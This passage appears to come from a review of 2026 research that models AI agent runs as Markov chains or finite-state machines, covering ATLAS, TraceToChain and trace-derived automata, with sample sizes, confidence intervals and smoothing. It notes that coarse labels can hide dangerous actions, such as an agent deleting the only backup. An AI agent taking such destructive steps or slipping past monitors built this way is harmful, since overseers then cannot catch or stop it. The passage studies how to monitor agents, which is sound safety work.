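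They tested this on a security-testing agent, with 20 runs for each of 12 tasks. In the chain for one task, the agent used a decisive discovery immediately in only 30% of cases and otherwise kept exploring. A developer could hardly see that in a single log. But 20 runs is a small sample, and if the 30% stands for 6 cases out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%.

The labels can also obscure dangerous actions. If the language model puts "delete a temporary file" and "delete the only backup" into one category, the chain may not distinguish them, and 20 runs may include too few backup deletions for the algorithm to separate the two. *ATLAS* is a proof of concept and doesn't guarantee that the chain includes everything the agent can do.

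*Measuring the Unmeasurable (2026)* adds tests of whether such a chain fits the data. Its tool, TraceToChain, clusters the steps, checks whether the previous step helps to predict the next once the current one is known, and compares the chain's predictions with runs not used for fitting. It also adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition, so that no probability is zero. With ten clusters and 40 recorded steps from one of them, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of $1/(40+10+2)$, or 1.9%. This is better than zero, but well below the upper limit of 7.2% that 40 safe steps give.

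On controlled data for seven agent frameworks, the predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never more than 5.3 percentage points off. That is accurate enough to compare designs, but not to confirm a failure rate below 1%. The researchers have not yet validated the tool on raw records from two widely used agent benchmarks, SWE-bench and τ-bench.

*Automata from Agent Traces (2026)* reports that compact finite-state machines can help predict failures and stop runs early. The machines take milliseconds to build. An agent that used them as a memory of earlier workflows did better on all eight datasets than one with a competing memory method. The machines record which kind of step directly followed which, so they can join parts of different runs into a path no agent ever took.

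None of these studies provides a sound finite abstraction of a large language-model agent, or a safety proof for one trained by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks. The exact results cover at most 691 states of simple games, and the models of longer tasks describe only recorded runs.
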